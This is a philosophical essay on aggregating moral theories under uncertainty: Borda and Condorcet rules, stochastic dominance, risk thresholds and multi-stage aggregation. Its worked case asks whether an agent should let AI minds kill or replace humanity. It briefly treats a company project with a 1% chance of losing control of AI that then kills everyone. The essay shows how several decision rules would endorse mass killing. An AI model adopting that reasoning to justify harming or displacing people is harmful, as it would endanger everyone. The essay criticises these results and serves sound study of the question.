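Under both simple rules, Julia should convict. But a retrial is almost as likely to be the best option, and she is certain that it is at least second best, while there is a 65% chance that convicting is the worst option. A good rule should take account of more than which option ranks first.

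MacAskill and colleagues propose the Borda rule, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An option's Borda score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Ties count for nothing. The agent weights these scores by her credences and adds them up:

B(*A*) = *c*₁ × *b*₁(*A*) + *c*₂ × *b*₂(*A*) + …

Here *c*₁ is her credence in theory 1 and *b*₁(*A*) is option *A*'s Borda score under that theory. In Judge, a retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60, so Julia should order the retrial.

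### The worked case by rank

The same method gives a complete set of scores for the four options, with no need to invent a penalty.

| Option | Impartial (× 0.6) | Constraint (× 0.25) | Obligation (× 0.15) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0.60 |
| Fade | 1 | 1 | −1 | **0.70** |
| Share | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Keep | −3 | 1 | 3 | −1.10 |

Fade wins narrowly. Kill would win if the agent's credence in Constraint fell below about 23% while Impartial remained four times as credible as Obligation.

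Under the Borda rule, a theory can't outweigh the others just because its stakes are larger. Multiplying Impartial's original scores by a million would leave its ranking unchanged, and Kill's Borda score under Constraint is −3 whether the prohibition is absolute or mild. However, the rule also gives small and large differences within a theory the same weight. Under Impartial, it counts both the hundredth of a point between Kill and Fade and the 99 points between Share and Keep as a single step.

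MacAskill and colleagues recommend the plain Borda rule only when every theory is ordinal, so they would not discard Impartial's numbers in this way. These results therefore apply to an agent who thinks that Impartial, too, can only rank outcomes.

If Kill and Keep are the only options, Kill wins by 0.2 to −0.2. The Borda rule is equivalent to majority rule when there are two options, as Maskin (2024) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Here the majority is a majority of credence, and the views that oppose killing everyone have only 40%.

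Most other voting rules give the same result. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, with two options, only majority rule treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and always responds when an option gains support. A rule that protects people from a 60% credence in Impartial would therefore have to give Constraint more weight than its credence, or require more support for killing everyone than for leaving them alone.

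The higher bar is attractive, as it is in a criminal trial. A defender of the Borda rule can reply that the reasons for treating killing differently are moral ones, which the agent has already counted through her credence in Constraint. But a ranking of two options can't show how serious those reasons are.

### The case against Condorcet methods

An option's Borda score is also the sum of its margins in head-to-head contests against each other option. The margin in each contest is the agent's credence that the option is better minus her credence that it is worse.

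| Option | Against Kill | Against Fade | Against Share | Against Keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Fade | −0.20 | – | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.70** |
| Share | −0.20 | −0.45 | – | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Keep | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.45 | – | −1.10 |

Kill beats every other option by 60% to 40%. An option that wins all its pairwise contests is called a Condorcet winner. Condorcet methods always choose such an option if there is one, so they would all choose Kill.

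MacAskill and colleagues compare Condorcet methods and the Borda rule to ways of judging a tennis tournament. One player wins every match narrowly. Another loses narrowly to her but beats everyone else easily. They don't find it obvious who should win. They acknowledge that Condorcet methods are the gold standard in voting theory, but they prefer the Borda rule because the agent's credences can change.

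They require that if the agent becomes more confident in a theory, the result should not become worse by that theory's lights. They call this Updating Consistency, and show how a Condorcet method can violate it in a case called Tactical Decisions. Jane, a military commander, must take aid through enemy territory. Each side has 100 soldiers, and she has four options:

- Hospital: she bombs a hospital as a distraction, which kills ten civilians, and every soldier survives.
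- Factory: she bombs an ammunition factory, which kills ten engineers, and 90 soldiers on each side survive.
- Light: she attacks nothing in advance and goes in moderately armed, and 75 soldiers on each side survive.
- Heavy: she arms her troops much more heavily, and 95 of them survive but no enemy soldiers do.

Jane has some credence in each of five theories. New arguments for the fifth then raise her credence in it from 1/16 to 5/20, while her credences in the other four stay in the same proportions to one another.

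| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise all deaths | 5/16 | 5/20 | Hospital, Factory, Light, Heavy |
| Ignore enemy soldiers' deaths | 3/16 | 3/20 | Heavy, Hospital, Factory, Light |
| Ignore them, and count killing as a means as slightly worse | 3/16 | 3/20 | Heavy, Hospital, Light, Factory |
| Never kill civilians as a means | 4/16 | 4/20 | Factory, Light, Heavy, Hospital |
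| Never kill civilians or engineers as a means | 1/16 | 5/20 | Light, Heavy, Factory, Hospital |

No option wins all its contests, so a Condorcet method needs a further rule for choosing. The Simpson–Kramer method chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. At first this is Heavy, which loses to Light by 4/16, while each of the other options has a defeat of at least 6/16. The update makes Jane more confident that it is wrong to kill engineers as a means, but it changes the method's choice to Factory, which involves killing ten engineers and whose worst defeat is now only 2/20.

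Other methods share this fault. MacAskill and colleagues cite Hervé Moulin's proof that every Condorcet method violates the equivalent condition for voters. The Borda rule satisfies the condition. In Jane's case, it switches from Hospital, which the theory that gained credence ranks last, to Heavy, which that theory ranks second.

This is a good objection to Condorcet methods as general rules, but the problem doesn't arise in the worked case. If the agent becomes more confident in Constraint and her credence in Impartial falls below one half, a Condorcet method switches from Kill to Fade, as it should.

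### Young's axioms

The economist Peyton Young gave a more general argument for the Borda rule in 1974. He proved that it is the only voting rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike, so swapping their names only swaps the names in the result.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters have any winners in common, those options and no others win when the groups vote together.
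- Cancellation: if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the options tie.

Faithfulness is hard to deny, since someone certain of a single theory should follow it. Consistency is more demanding, and Maskin calls it a very strong condition. MacAskill and colleagues rely on Updating Consistency instead. They say that only scoring rules satisfy it among the plausible voting rules commonly discussed. Scoring rules give an option points for its place in each ranking, and the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that also satisfies Cancellation.

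The worked case raises a doubt about Cancellation, because Obligation ranks the four options in the opposite order to Impartial. If the agent split her credence equally between these two theories, every contest would be a tie and all four options would score zero. The Borda rule would then allow her to choose Kill, even though Fade and Share are available and neither theory ranks either of them last.

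MacAskill and colleagues consider an objection of this kind. They reply that preferring the middle of the rankings is a form of risk aversion, and that if we shouldn't be risk-averse about amounts of choiceworthiness, we shouldn't be risk-averse about ranks either. This reply is not very convincing. It makes sense to be risk-neutral about amounts because they measure what is at stake. But if a ranking contains no information about the size of the gaps between options, it is unclear what being risk-neutral about ranks would involve.

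### Adding and removing options

Fade beats Kill only because of how well it does against Share and Keep. If either of those options is removed, Kill wins by 0.40 to 0.25. An agent who has decided on Fade would therefore have to switch to killing everyone if she learned that it was too late for Keep, an option she wasn't going to choose.

Adding an option can have the same effect. Suppose the agent discovers a second way to kill everyone. Impartial and Obligation both rank it just below Kill, perhaps because it is slightly slower and more painful, while Constraint forbids both equally. Kill's score rises to 1.35 because two of the theories rank it above the new method, and Fade's score falls to 0.50 because it loses to the new method, so Kill wins.

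Voting theorists call near-copies of a candidate clones, and adding one can change which option wins under the Borda rule. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a trolley case. Sophie can do nothing while a train kills five people, flick a switch so that it kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. With their numbers, flicking the switch wins. But if she can flick it either left or right, with the same effect, doing nothing wins.

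They repair the rule by giving each option a size, which they call a measure, as in variance voting. An option's Borda score becomes the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If Sophie's three original options each have a size of one third, the two ways of flicking the switch share one third between them, and flicking it wins, as it did before.

MacAskill and colleagues demonstrate this repair only for clones that every theory ranks equally, but some theories rank the two ways of killing differently. If each of the four original options has a measure of 1, and the second method gets a share *m* of Kill's measure, Kill scores 0.60 + 0.75*m* and Fade stays at 0.70. An equal split gives Kill 0.975, so Kill still wins. Fade wins only if *m* is below about 13%.

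The repair also assumes that options have sizes before anyone evaluates them morally, and it isn't clear what would settle these sizes. Share might be larger than Keep, because there are many ways to divide resources and fewer ways to create no successors. Kill might be larger than either, because there are a great many ways to kill people. For the original four options, Fade beats Kill only if Share and Keep together make up more than four ninths of the total. It is hard to believe that the case against killing everyone depends on that proportion.

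Clones are one example of a wider problem. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, objects that the Borda rule is far too sensitive to options that every voter ranks below some other option. The same problem arises for moral uncertainty, which Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, lists as a possible application of methods for combining rankings. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory that ranks Share first, Kill second and any crueller ways of killing everyone last, and 1% credence in a theory that ranks Kill first, the crueller ways next and Share last. With only Share and Kill available, Share wins easily. But if 99 crueller methods are added, Kill wins, although both theories rank all of them below Kill.

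The 1% theory gains its influence because it ranks Kill and Share a hundred places apart, while the 99% theory ranks them next to each other. This differs from the usual kind of fanaticism because it involves no infinite penalty or enormous future.

As a remedy, Nehring proposes to keep the head-to-head margins but weight opponents unequally, depending on the voters' rankings. An option that nobody would choose could then count for little. In the worked case, one way to do this is to weight each opponent by the credence that it is best, dividing Constraint's 25% equally among its three permitted options. Kill then scores 0.08 and Fade 0.02, so Kill wins. This weighting makes the rule less sensitive to bad options, but it also removes most of the support that Fade got from beating Share and Keep.

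### Hidden numbers in the rankings

The Borda rule may also fail to take ordinal theories at face value. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, objects that infinitely many sets of scores fit any given ranking, and that an ordinal theory gives no reason to prefer one of them. Obligation's ranking, for example, fits 3, 1, −1 and −3 no better than it fits 3, 1, −1 and −3,000. The Borda rule uses the first set, which amounts to claiming that every step is the same size, so that the step from Fade down to Kill is no larger than the step from Keep down to Share.

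Maskin defends inferring strength of preference from ranks. Suppose an outsider knows how a voter ranks *x*, *y* and *z*, but has no other information that distinguishes them. If *z* lies between *x* and *y*, the outsider should expect a larger gap between *x* and *y* than if *z* lies above or below both. Maskin shows that this is the only comparison of strength that rankings can support without further assumptions. He therefore thinks a voting rule may take account of how many options lie between two others.

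Borda scores can approximate the strength of voters' preferences when the ballot doesn't record it, but they can't do this for a theory that has no strengths to record. As Tarsney says, the rule's sensitivity to other options seems reasonable only if the scores are an imperfect substitute for hidden cardinal information.

Even where there are real strengths, the agent usually knows too much about the options for Maskin's argument to apply. An outsider should expect a larger gap between Kill and Fade when the second way of killing comes between them in Impartial's ranking. But the agent already knows that the gap is a hundredth of a point, and discovering another way of killing doesn't change that.

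Tarsney accepts that Borda scores are a natural way to turn ranks into numbers, and he doesn't rest his case on the charge of arbitrariness, because philosophers can nearly always find some justification for a rule. His broader point is that moral theories have more kinds of structure than ordinal and cardinal. A theory might have infinite values or several dimensions, or it might only divide options into permissible and impermissible, as an extreme libertarian view made up entirely of side-constraints would. Constraint has this last structure, and Impartial assigns amounts of value, so the agent needs a way to combine the two.

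### Combining a prohibition with an amount of value

Tarsney compares three strategies for an agent whose theories differ in structure. Structural enrichment adds information to the simpler theories until they match the richer ones. Structural depletion uses only what all the theories have in common. Multi-stage aggregation combines similar theories first and then combines the results.

MacAskill and colleagues favour a form of enrichment. They tentatively suggest giving ordinal theories Borda scores, leaving cardinal theories with their own scores, and using variance voting to give both kinds equal influence. In the worked case, this gives scores of 0.55 for Share, 0.43 for Fade, −0.28 for Kill and −0.69 for Keep.

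Share beats Fade because Impartial's scores now reflect how little is lost by leaving humans 1% of the resources. The extra way of killing also causes less trouble, since Share still wins if that option scores halfway between Kill and Fade on Impartial's scale. Constraint does well under enrichment because a bare prohibition gets as much influence for its credence as a theory with a detailed scale of value. But Kill still wins when Kill and Keep are the only options.

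Depletion leaves Constraint unchanged but discards Impartial's information about how much better one option is than another. If the agent looks only at which options each theory permits, Kill is permissible with 60% credence, Keep with 40%, and Fade and Share with 25% each. If she keeps the full rankings and uses a Condorcet method, Kill wins again. Either way, she decides without using the most important fact in favour of a compromise, that Fade is almost as good as Kill even under Impartial.

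Tarsney shows that ignoring amounts can leave an agent worse off according to every theory she believes. Suppose she finds three theories equally credible and faces three choices. In each choice, one option is worth 1 point on two of the theories, and the other is worth 10 points on the third, which is a different theory each time. Depletion picks the option that two theories favour, so she ends up with 2 points on each theory. If she had always chosen the other option, she would have had 10 points on each.

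We don't usually treat uncertainty about facts this way. If there is a 49% chance that your coffee contains deadly poison, drinking it is probably harmless, but you still shouldn't. A defender of depletion has to explain why we should consider how bad the possible outcomes are when we doubt the facts, but not when we doubt a moral theory.

Tarsney cautiously prefers multi-stage aggregation, which he illustrates with a case about a driver named Carl. Someone has sabotaged Carl's brakes, and his truck is about to kill five people. Betty can save them only by destroying the truck, which would kill Carl and ruin a dozen priceless works of art.

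| Theory | Credence | Destroy the truck | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure and pain matter | 30% | −30 | −100 |
| Art also matters for its own sake | 30% | −230 | −100 |
| Betty may kill an innocent threat | 25% | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Betty may not kill an innocent threat | 15% | Impermissible | Permissible |

If Betty counts only which theories permit each option, she destroys the truck, by 55% to 45%. But the first two theories share a scale, so Tarsney combines them by expected choiceworthiness before counting. Destroying the truck scores −78 and doing nothing scores −60, so these theories' combined 60% goes to doing nothing, which wins by 75% to 25%.

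In the worked case, Impartial is the only theory with amounts, so the first stage changes nothing. Impartial enters the second stage with 60% of the agent's credence and Kill as its best option, and Constraint loses the vote. Surprisingly, Constraint would protect people better if it replaced its absolute prohibition on killing everyone with a very small penalty on Impartial's scale. The agent would then combine the two theories in the first stage, where a penalty of only 0.03 points would put Fade ahead of Kill. Together, the two theories would support Fade with a combined credence of 85%.

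Tarsney doesn't discuss this consequence, and it is a serious problem for his approach as a way to respect rights. A believer in Constraint could try to avoid it by accepting a finite penalty, but large enough stakes would then outweigh the penalty in the first stage.

MacAskill and colleagues have a different objection to multi-stage aggregation: it violates Updating Consistency. Suppose an agent has 4/9 credence in an ordinal theory that ranks *A* above *B* above *C*. The rest is split between two theories with a common scale, one with 2/9 that scores the options 20, 10 and 0, and one with 3/9 that scores them 0, 10 and 20. Together, these two theories favour *C*, and their combined 5/9 outweighs the ordinal theory's 4/9. If the agent then gives up the theory with 2/9, the ordinal theory's share rises to 4/7 and *A* wins, even though the agent has lost confidence in a theory that ranked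 *A* first.

Tarsney replies that their own approach has the same fault. Suppose two theories on a common scale slightly prefer *A* to *B*, while a third, on a different scale, prefers *B*. One of the first two also regards an irrelevant option *C* as catastrophic. That extreme score stretches the common scale so much that variance voting almost erases the preference for *A*, and *B* wins. If the agent gives up the theory that regards *C* as catastrophic, *A* wins.

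Doubt about the facts can cause similar reversals. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this and tentatively propose averaging over moral and factual possibilities together, even though this overrides risk-averse moral theories. Their proposal doesn't help with the case of *C*, where all the uncertainty is moral. Tarsney concludes that probably no plausible rule satisfies Updating Consistency in general. If he is right, we can no longer reject Condorcet methods for violating the condition, which was the main reason to prefer the Borda rule to a method that chooses Kill.

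## Limits on moral risk and stochastic dominance

When Kill and Keep are the only options, most rules for combining rankings permit Kill if the agent has 60% credence in Impartial. One way to stop a bare majority of credence from permitting mass killing is to limit the moral risk an agent may take. A threshold view forbids an act once the probability that it violates a constraint exceeds some level *t*, however much good the act would do. Below *t*, the agent may weigh the benefits in the usual way. The agent's 25% credence in Constraint therefore rules out Kill if *t* is 10%, but not if *t* is 30%.

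### Jansenists, Jesuits and the search for a number

Catholic theologians argued about such limits in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jansenists, a strict movement within the Church, held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents were more permissive, holding, for instance, that someone may act on a principle at least as probable as the one forbidding the act. Probabilism, the doctrine later associated with the Jesuits, could allow even more. The Portal to Jesuit Studies' *December 2017* (2017), a notice of Stefania Tutino's history of the subject, describes it as permission to follow any probable opinion, "no matter how disputable". Since two opposite opinions could both be probable, the word can't have meant "more likely than not" here.

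According to the National Catholic Reporter's *Saint Cicero & the Jesuits, Part II*, Blaise Pascal, who sided with the Jansenists, called probabilism a "total subversion of the law of God". The article adds that even the keenest probabilists wanted people to be certain in practice that they were acting rightly, and left only the theoretical question open. Catholic Answers reports that the Holy See condemned both extremes: rigorism, which demanded near-certainty that an act was lawful, and laxism, which accepted a slight probability. Probabiliorism lay between them, and allows someone to take the morally riskier course only if it is more likely than not to be permissible.

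These theologians did not use numerical credences, but if we translate their positions into numbers, all of these systems except rigorism would permit an agent with 60% credence in Impartial to order Kill.

A modern threshold has to be a number, and critics find any such number as arbitrary as the cut-off for ignoring tiny credences. They ask why the limit on the risk of killing an innocent person should be 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to answer them by deriving a threshold from a principle that is very hard to reject.

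### Tarsney's threshold of one half

Suppose someone offers you a choice of two free tickets on the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. The Tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but it gives you the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2, so you should take it.

The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket. In general, option *A* stochastically dominates option *B* if

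P(*CW*(*A*) ≥ *x*) ≥ P(*CW*(*B*) ≥ *x*)

for every level of choiceworthiness *x*, and the left side is strictly greater for at least one *x*. It is difficult to see how anyone could justify choosing *B*. Whatever merit you find in it, *A* is at least as likely to be at least that good.

The test compares results only by rank. It never multiplies a score by a probability, so it can handle an absolute duty without the trouble that infinite penalties cause for MEC.

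In Tarsney's example, you have tickets to a game this afternoon, but you vaguely remember promising your friend Petunia that you would help paint her house then. You can't reach her to ask. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than any result that doesn't involve a duty, and breaking one is worse than any such result, so Tarsney writes their values as plus and minus infinity. The table gives the chance that each choice turns out at least as well as each possible result.

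| At least as good as | Paint (50% chance you promised) | Game (50%) | Paint (49%) | Game (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise (−∞) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Painting, no promise (5) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Game, no promise (20) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Keeping a promise (+∞) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

At 50%, painting dominates the game because it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. At 49%, it no longer dominates, because the game is more likely to produce a result worth at least 20. The threshold of one half follows from this comparison, so nobody has to choose it.

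The same calculation works when the doubt is purely moral. Suppose you know that you agreed to help while on a strong painkiller, but you are unsure whether a promise made in that state is binding. If your credence that it is binding is at least 0.5, you should help.

Doubt about the benefits can lower the threshold. If your team has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would make the game worth −10, painting dominates once there is at least a 40% chance that you promised.

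### Kill against Keep

To apply this to the worked case, suppose for simplicity that the agent has credence only in Constraint, at *c*, and Impartial, at 1 − *c*. Kill is worth 100 if Impartial is true and −∞ if Constraint is true. Keep is worth 0 if Impartial is true, and its value if Constraint is true depends on whether respecting the constraint earns positive credit.

| Chance of being worth at least | Kill | Keep, with infinite credit | Keep, with no credit |
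|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 − *c* | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 − *c* | *c* | 0 |
| +∞ | 0 | *c* | 0 |

With infinite credit, Keep dominates Kill exactly when *c* ≥ 1 − *c*, so the credence *c* must be at least 50%. The agent in the worked case has only 25%. If she also treated Obligation as an absolute duty, the total would rise to 40%, and Keep still would not dominate.

With no credit, Keep has no chance of being worth 100, while Kill has some chance of being worth that much whenever *c* is below 1. Someone who is 99.9% sure that Kill is an absolutely forbidden massacre could therefore order it without choosing a dominated option.

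So the result depends on whether refraining from murder earns moral credit or only avoids a wrong. Infinite credit is fairly natural in Petunia's case, because keeping a promise to her means doing something for her. It is less natural for Keep, because Nozick's constraints limit how we may pursue our goals, and most of us don't think we earn merit just by not killing anyone. In the worked case, Keep is simply permitted under Constraint, which fits the column with no credit.

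The threshold also doesn't reflect how little the agent would lose by avoiding the killings. Fade is only a hundredth of a point worse than Kill under Impartial, but with infinite credit, Fade still dominates only if the agent's credence in Constraint reaches 0.5. Stochastic dominance therefore can't be a complete account of moral risk.

Tarsney admits that a threshold of one half looks lax for serious wrongs. A judge should surely worry about punishing a defendant who has a 0.49 probability of being innocent. He replies that avoiding dominated options may be only one requirement among several, in which case believers in rights can add stricter ones. He also suggests that, below the threshold, the results can be no worse than those of the best form of consequentialism. That offers little reassurance here, because Impartial is a form of consequentialism and recommends Kill.

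A more promising reply appeals to background uncertainty. Suppose each option's total value is its own payoff plus a background amount that the agent can't predict and that has the same distribution whatever she does. Tarsney cites a result from another of his papers, *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), to show that one option can then dominate another that it otherwise wouldn't. The argument no longer has to assign credit for respecting a constraint, and the threshold can be arbitrarily close to zero, depending on how uncertain the background is. The threshold also rises with what the agent gives up by choosing the safe option, and falls as the wrong becomes more serious.

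To see why, suppose the background amount is equally likely to be positive or negative, its average size is 1,000 points, and larger amounts are exponentially rarer. An extra 100 points then makes an option at most about 10.5% more likely to reach any given total. Kill brings those points only if Constraint is false, so its advantage disappears once 1.105 × (1 − *c*) is no more than 1. Keep therefore dominates Kill once *c*, the credence in Constraint, reaches about 9.5%. Fade gives up far fewer points than Keep, so it dominates Kill at a credence of about one in 100,000.

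These thresholds are much better, but they depend heavily on the background. If the background followed a bell curve, where extreme amounts are far rarer, Keep would not dominate at any credence below 1. Large stakes can outweigh this protection too. If the AI future were 100 times as valuable against the same background, the threshold for Keep would rise from 9.5% to 99.995%. Tarsney says he lacks the space to argue that constraints involve the right kind of background uncertainty, and without that argument the agent can't rely on this protection.

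### Two Skiers

Even a well-motivated threshold can be hard to apply when several risks are considered together. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers on different paths down a slope, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. You are certain that you should kill someone who is deliberately trying to murder others, and that you must never kill someone who endangers them by accident. You think each skier is probably a murderer, but you aren't sure, and whether one is a murderer is independent of whether the other is.

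If each skier is innocent with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − (1 − *p*)². Fake Nous' *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, a blog post that makes the same point about criminal trials, uses a limit of 5% and a 4% chance that each of two defendants is innocent. With those figures, you may shoot either skier alone, but shooting both is forbidden because it carries a 7.84% risk of killing an innocent person. You might reply that each shot is a separate act, but then you could kill both skiers with two bullets and not with a single bullet that hits both, which is hard to believe.

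In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that constraints rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. The limit should therefore apply to the risk of wronging each person, not to the total risk of wronging someone. Each skier has a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both, no matter how many bullets you use.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) objects that the puzzle returns when several acts threaten the same person. He also describes a soldier, Joe, who can end a just war in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. Joe can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building that holds 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent and a 90% chance that all are combatants. Or he can have a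 computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing its million innocent inhabitants.

If the limit is a 10% risk to any one person, Joe may bomb the building or destroy a city, but he may not shoot the brother. This is a very strong objection to using the individual limit alone. It shows that we also have to consider how many people could die, though the risk to each person may still matter.

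Tarsney instead proposes judging each choice separately. Shooting two skiers with one bullet involves two choices if you could have spared either of them. But if you can only kill both or neither, you make just one choice, and the total risk makes it wrong to shoot. He accepts that this is very counterintuitive, since you may shoot both only if you could have shot just one.

He thinks absolutists must accept some such drawback. Suppose you are permitted to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If you may do this 1,000 times, with separate risks each time, you are almost certain to kill someone innocent. It then seems arbitrary to forbid taking all 1,000 risks by pressing a single button, or pressing that button when you know that exactly ten innocent people will die and 10,000 will be saved. But if you may do that, the constraint isn't absolute, so an absolutist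 has to reject one of these steps, even though each is small.

### One principle and eight billion victims

The risks in Two Skiers add up because one skier's innocence is independent of the other's. Similarly, if 20 suspects each had an independent 25% chance of being innocent, anyone who shot them all would have a greater than 99% chance of killing at least one innocent person. Doubt about Constraint doesn't add up this way, because the principle protects either every innocent person or none. Someone with 25% credence in Constraint therefore runs the same 25% risk of violating it whether they kill one innocent person or eight billion.

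Two Skiers is therefore no objection to a limit on moral risk when the doubt is about a single principle. The probability that the agent is violating Constraint stays the same however many people she kills and however she groups the killings into acts. The total risk also equals the risk of wronging each individual, so Aboodi and colleagues have nothing to correct.

But such a limit treats killing everyone like killing one person. An agent with a limit of 30% could order one murder and then every other murder without exceeding it, because the number of victims affects how much wrong she does if Constraint is true, not how likely Constraint is to be true. She could lower the limit as the number of victims grows, which seems right. But a rule that depends on both the seriousness and the probability of a possible wrong is close to MEC, and Tarsney thinks it would lose much of what is distinctive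 about constraints.

Doubts about different principles can still compound. Suppose a plan involves killing, deception and theft, and the agent has 10% credence in an absolute prohibition on each. If the three prohibitions are independent, the agent should have about 27% credence that the plan violates at least one of them.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith suggests another way to set limits, which is to measure some risks by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how probable it is. This might suit a medicine that normally works, since a fatal reaction would be abnormal. It is hard to apply to moral doubt, because Constraint could be true without anything abnormal happening.

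### A project that might kill everyone

Few people would choose Kill, but some might accept a small chance of the same result. Suppose a company plans to create AI minds that share the world with us, with a 1% chance that it will lose control of them and they will kill everyone. This risk is factual, but, like the risk in Huemer's building, it falls on everyone together. By contrast, a factory's pollution might give each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-billion chance of dying.

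| Project | Risk to each person | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI minds | 1% | 1% | 80 million |
| Factory | One in a billion | 99.97% | 8 |

A 5% limit on the total risk permits the AI project and forbids the factory, even though the AI project's expected death toll is ten million times higher. A 0.1% limit on the risk to each person gives a more sensible result. So the proposal of Aboodi and colleagues does well in this case if the limit is low enough, although it fails in Joe's case.

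The company's moral doubt complicates the calculation. If Constraint forbids only the killing itself, the company violates it only if the disaster happens and Constraint is true. With 25% credence in Constraint, the chance of that is 0.25%. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that recklessly endangering someone may violate their rights even if no harm results. If Constraint also forbids risking everyone's lives, the company has a 25% chance of violating it as soon as the project begins. A 1% limit would permit the project on the narrower reading and forbid it on the broader one, so the company needs to know what Constraint covers before it can use any limit.

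Repeated projects raise the factual risk but not the moral doubt. If 50 companies each run a separate 1% risk of killing everyone, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. On the narrower reading, the chance that someone violates Constraint rises from 0.25% to about 10% and can never exceed 25%. Each company could still say that it had stayed below its own limit. Huemer raises a similar problem about juries. If we count only each agent's own risks, the proof needed to convict a defendant could depend on which other trials the jurors had served in.

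van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, thinks a public decision about risk needs more than a calculation. He lists rival principles from the ethics of risk. People might have to give informed consent, for example, or the risk might have to belong to a fair system that benefits those exposed to it, or any damage might have to be repairable. A project that could kill everyone does badly by all three, however low the probability. Nobody could repair the damage, and eight billion people have not agreed to the gamble.

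He objects to MEC because officials who relied on it could explain their arithmetic but not the moral reasons for their decision. In his example of a government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic, MEC favours a full lockdown, the Borda rule a partial one and maximin none. Citing the chosen formula would do little to justify a lockdown to the people confined by it.

Van de Poel's alternative is to consider moral uncertainty from the start, which might favour extra precautions or plans that people can later change. He suggests judging a decision's possible outcomes by several moral theories and trying to avoid those that are unacceptable under any credible theory. This is good advice for a project that might kill everyone, and it gives the company reasons it can state in public. But he doesn't offer a complete procedure, and relying on "credible" theories raises the original problem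 again. Someone has to decide how much credence a theory needs to count, and if the threshold is very low, almost every project will be unacceptable under some credible theory.

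## Dividing resources and bargaining between moral views

If an agent found an option that nearly satisfied every view she takes seriously, she might not have to decide how much credence a view needs before it counts. Share is the obvious candidate, because AI minds get 99% of the resources, nobody is killed, and humanity continues.

### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, recommend a compromise of this kind. They expect that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being from a given amount of resources than people do. Such minds might think thousands of times faster than we do, need far fewer resources to live, and feel pleasures no human brain can produce. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, anyone who judges outcomes by total well-being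 has a strong reason to give it to the digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a split in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. To a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, they think it may be over 90% as good as humans having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is about two billion times the power humanity uses today.

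They offer the split as a hedge against moral error, a way to respect different moral views, and a way to avoid conflict. The last reason applies even to someone who is certain of Impartial, since she still has to deal with people who aren't.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that the paper confuses two ways in which digital minds could outweigh us. The paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals who use resources well, but its first reason for expecting them is that digital minds can multiply quickly. Rapid copying makes the group larger without giving any member a stronger claim. This matters to people who compare claims one at a time instead of adding them up. But most of the paper's other reasons, such as faster thought and greater pleasure, concern individuals, so the objection undermines only part of the case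 for super-beneficiaries.

### How little credence a compromise needs

Suppose the agent has credence *c* in Constraint and 1 − *c* in Impartial, and that the two views have equal stakes. Kill scores 100 under Impartial and −100 under Constraint, and Keep scores 0 under both. Kill's expected score is 100(1 − *c*) − 100*c*, which is positive when *c* is below 50%. If she has no other options, she needs at least 50% credence in Constraint to refuse to order the killings.

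Now add Shulman and Bostrom's split, which costs Impartial 0.01% of its value and breaks no constraint. It beats Kill if

99.99(1 − *c*) > 100(1 − *c*) − 100*c*,

which is true once *c* passes about 0.01%. For Share, which costs a full 1%, the figure is about 1%. As with Fade, a cheap alternative to Kill greatly lowers the credence the agent needs to rule it out.

This calculation uses only MEC, so we don't need a special theory of compromise to prefer Share to Kill. But it gives no reason to prefer Share to Fade, which Constraint also permits, so that preference depends on Obligation.

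### Near space and far space

One proposal from an online discussion would divide the universe by distance between two hypothetical people. One wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies. The other is impartial, comfortable with risk, and doesn't care whether minds run on brains or computers. The first would get everything within a billion light years of Earth, and the second everything beyond.

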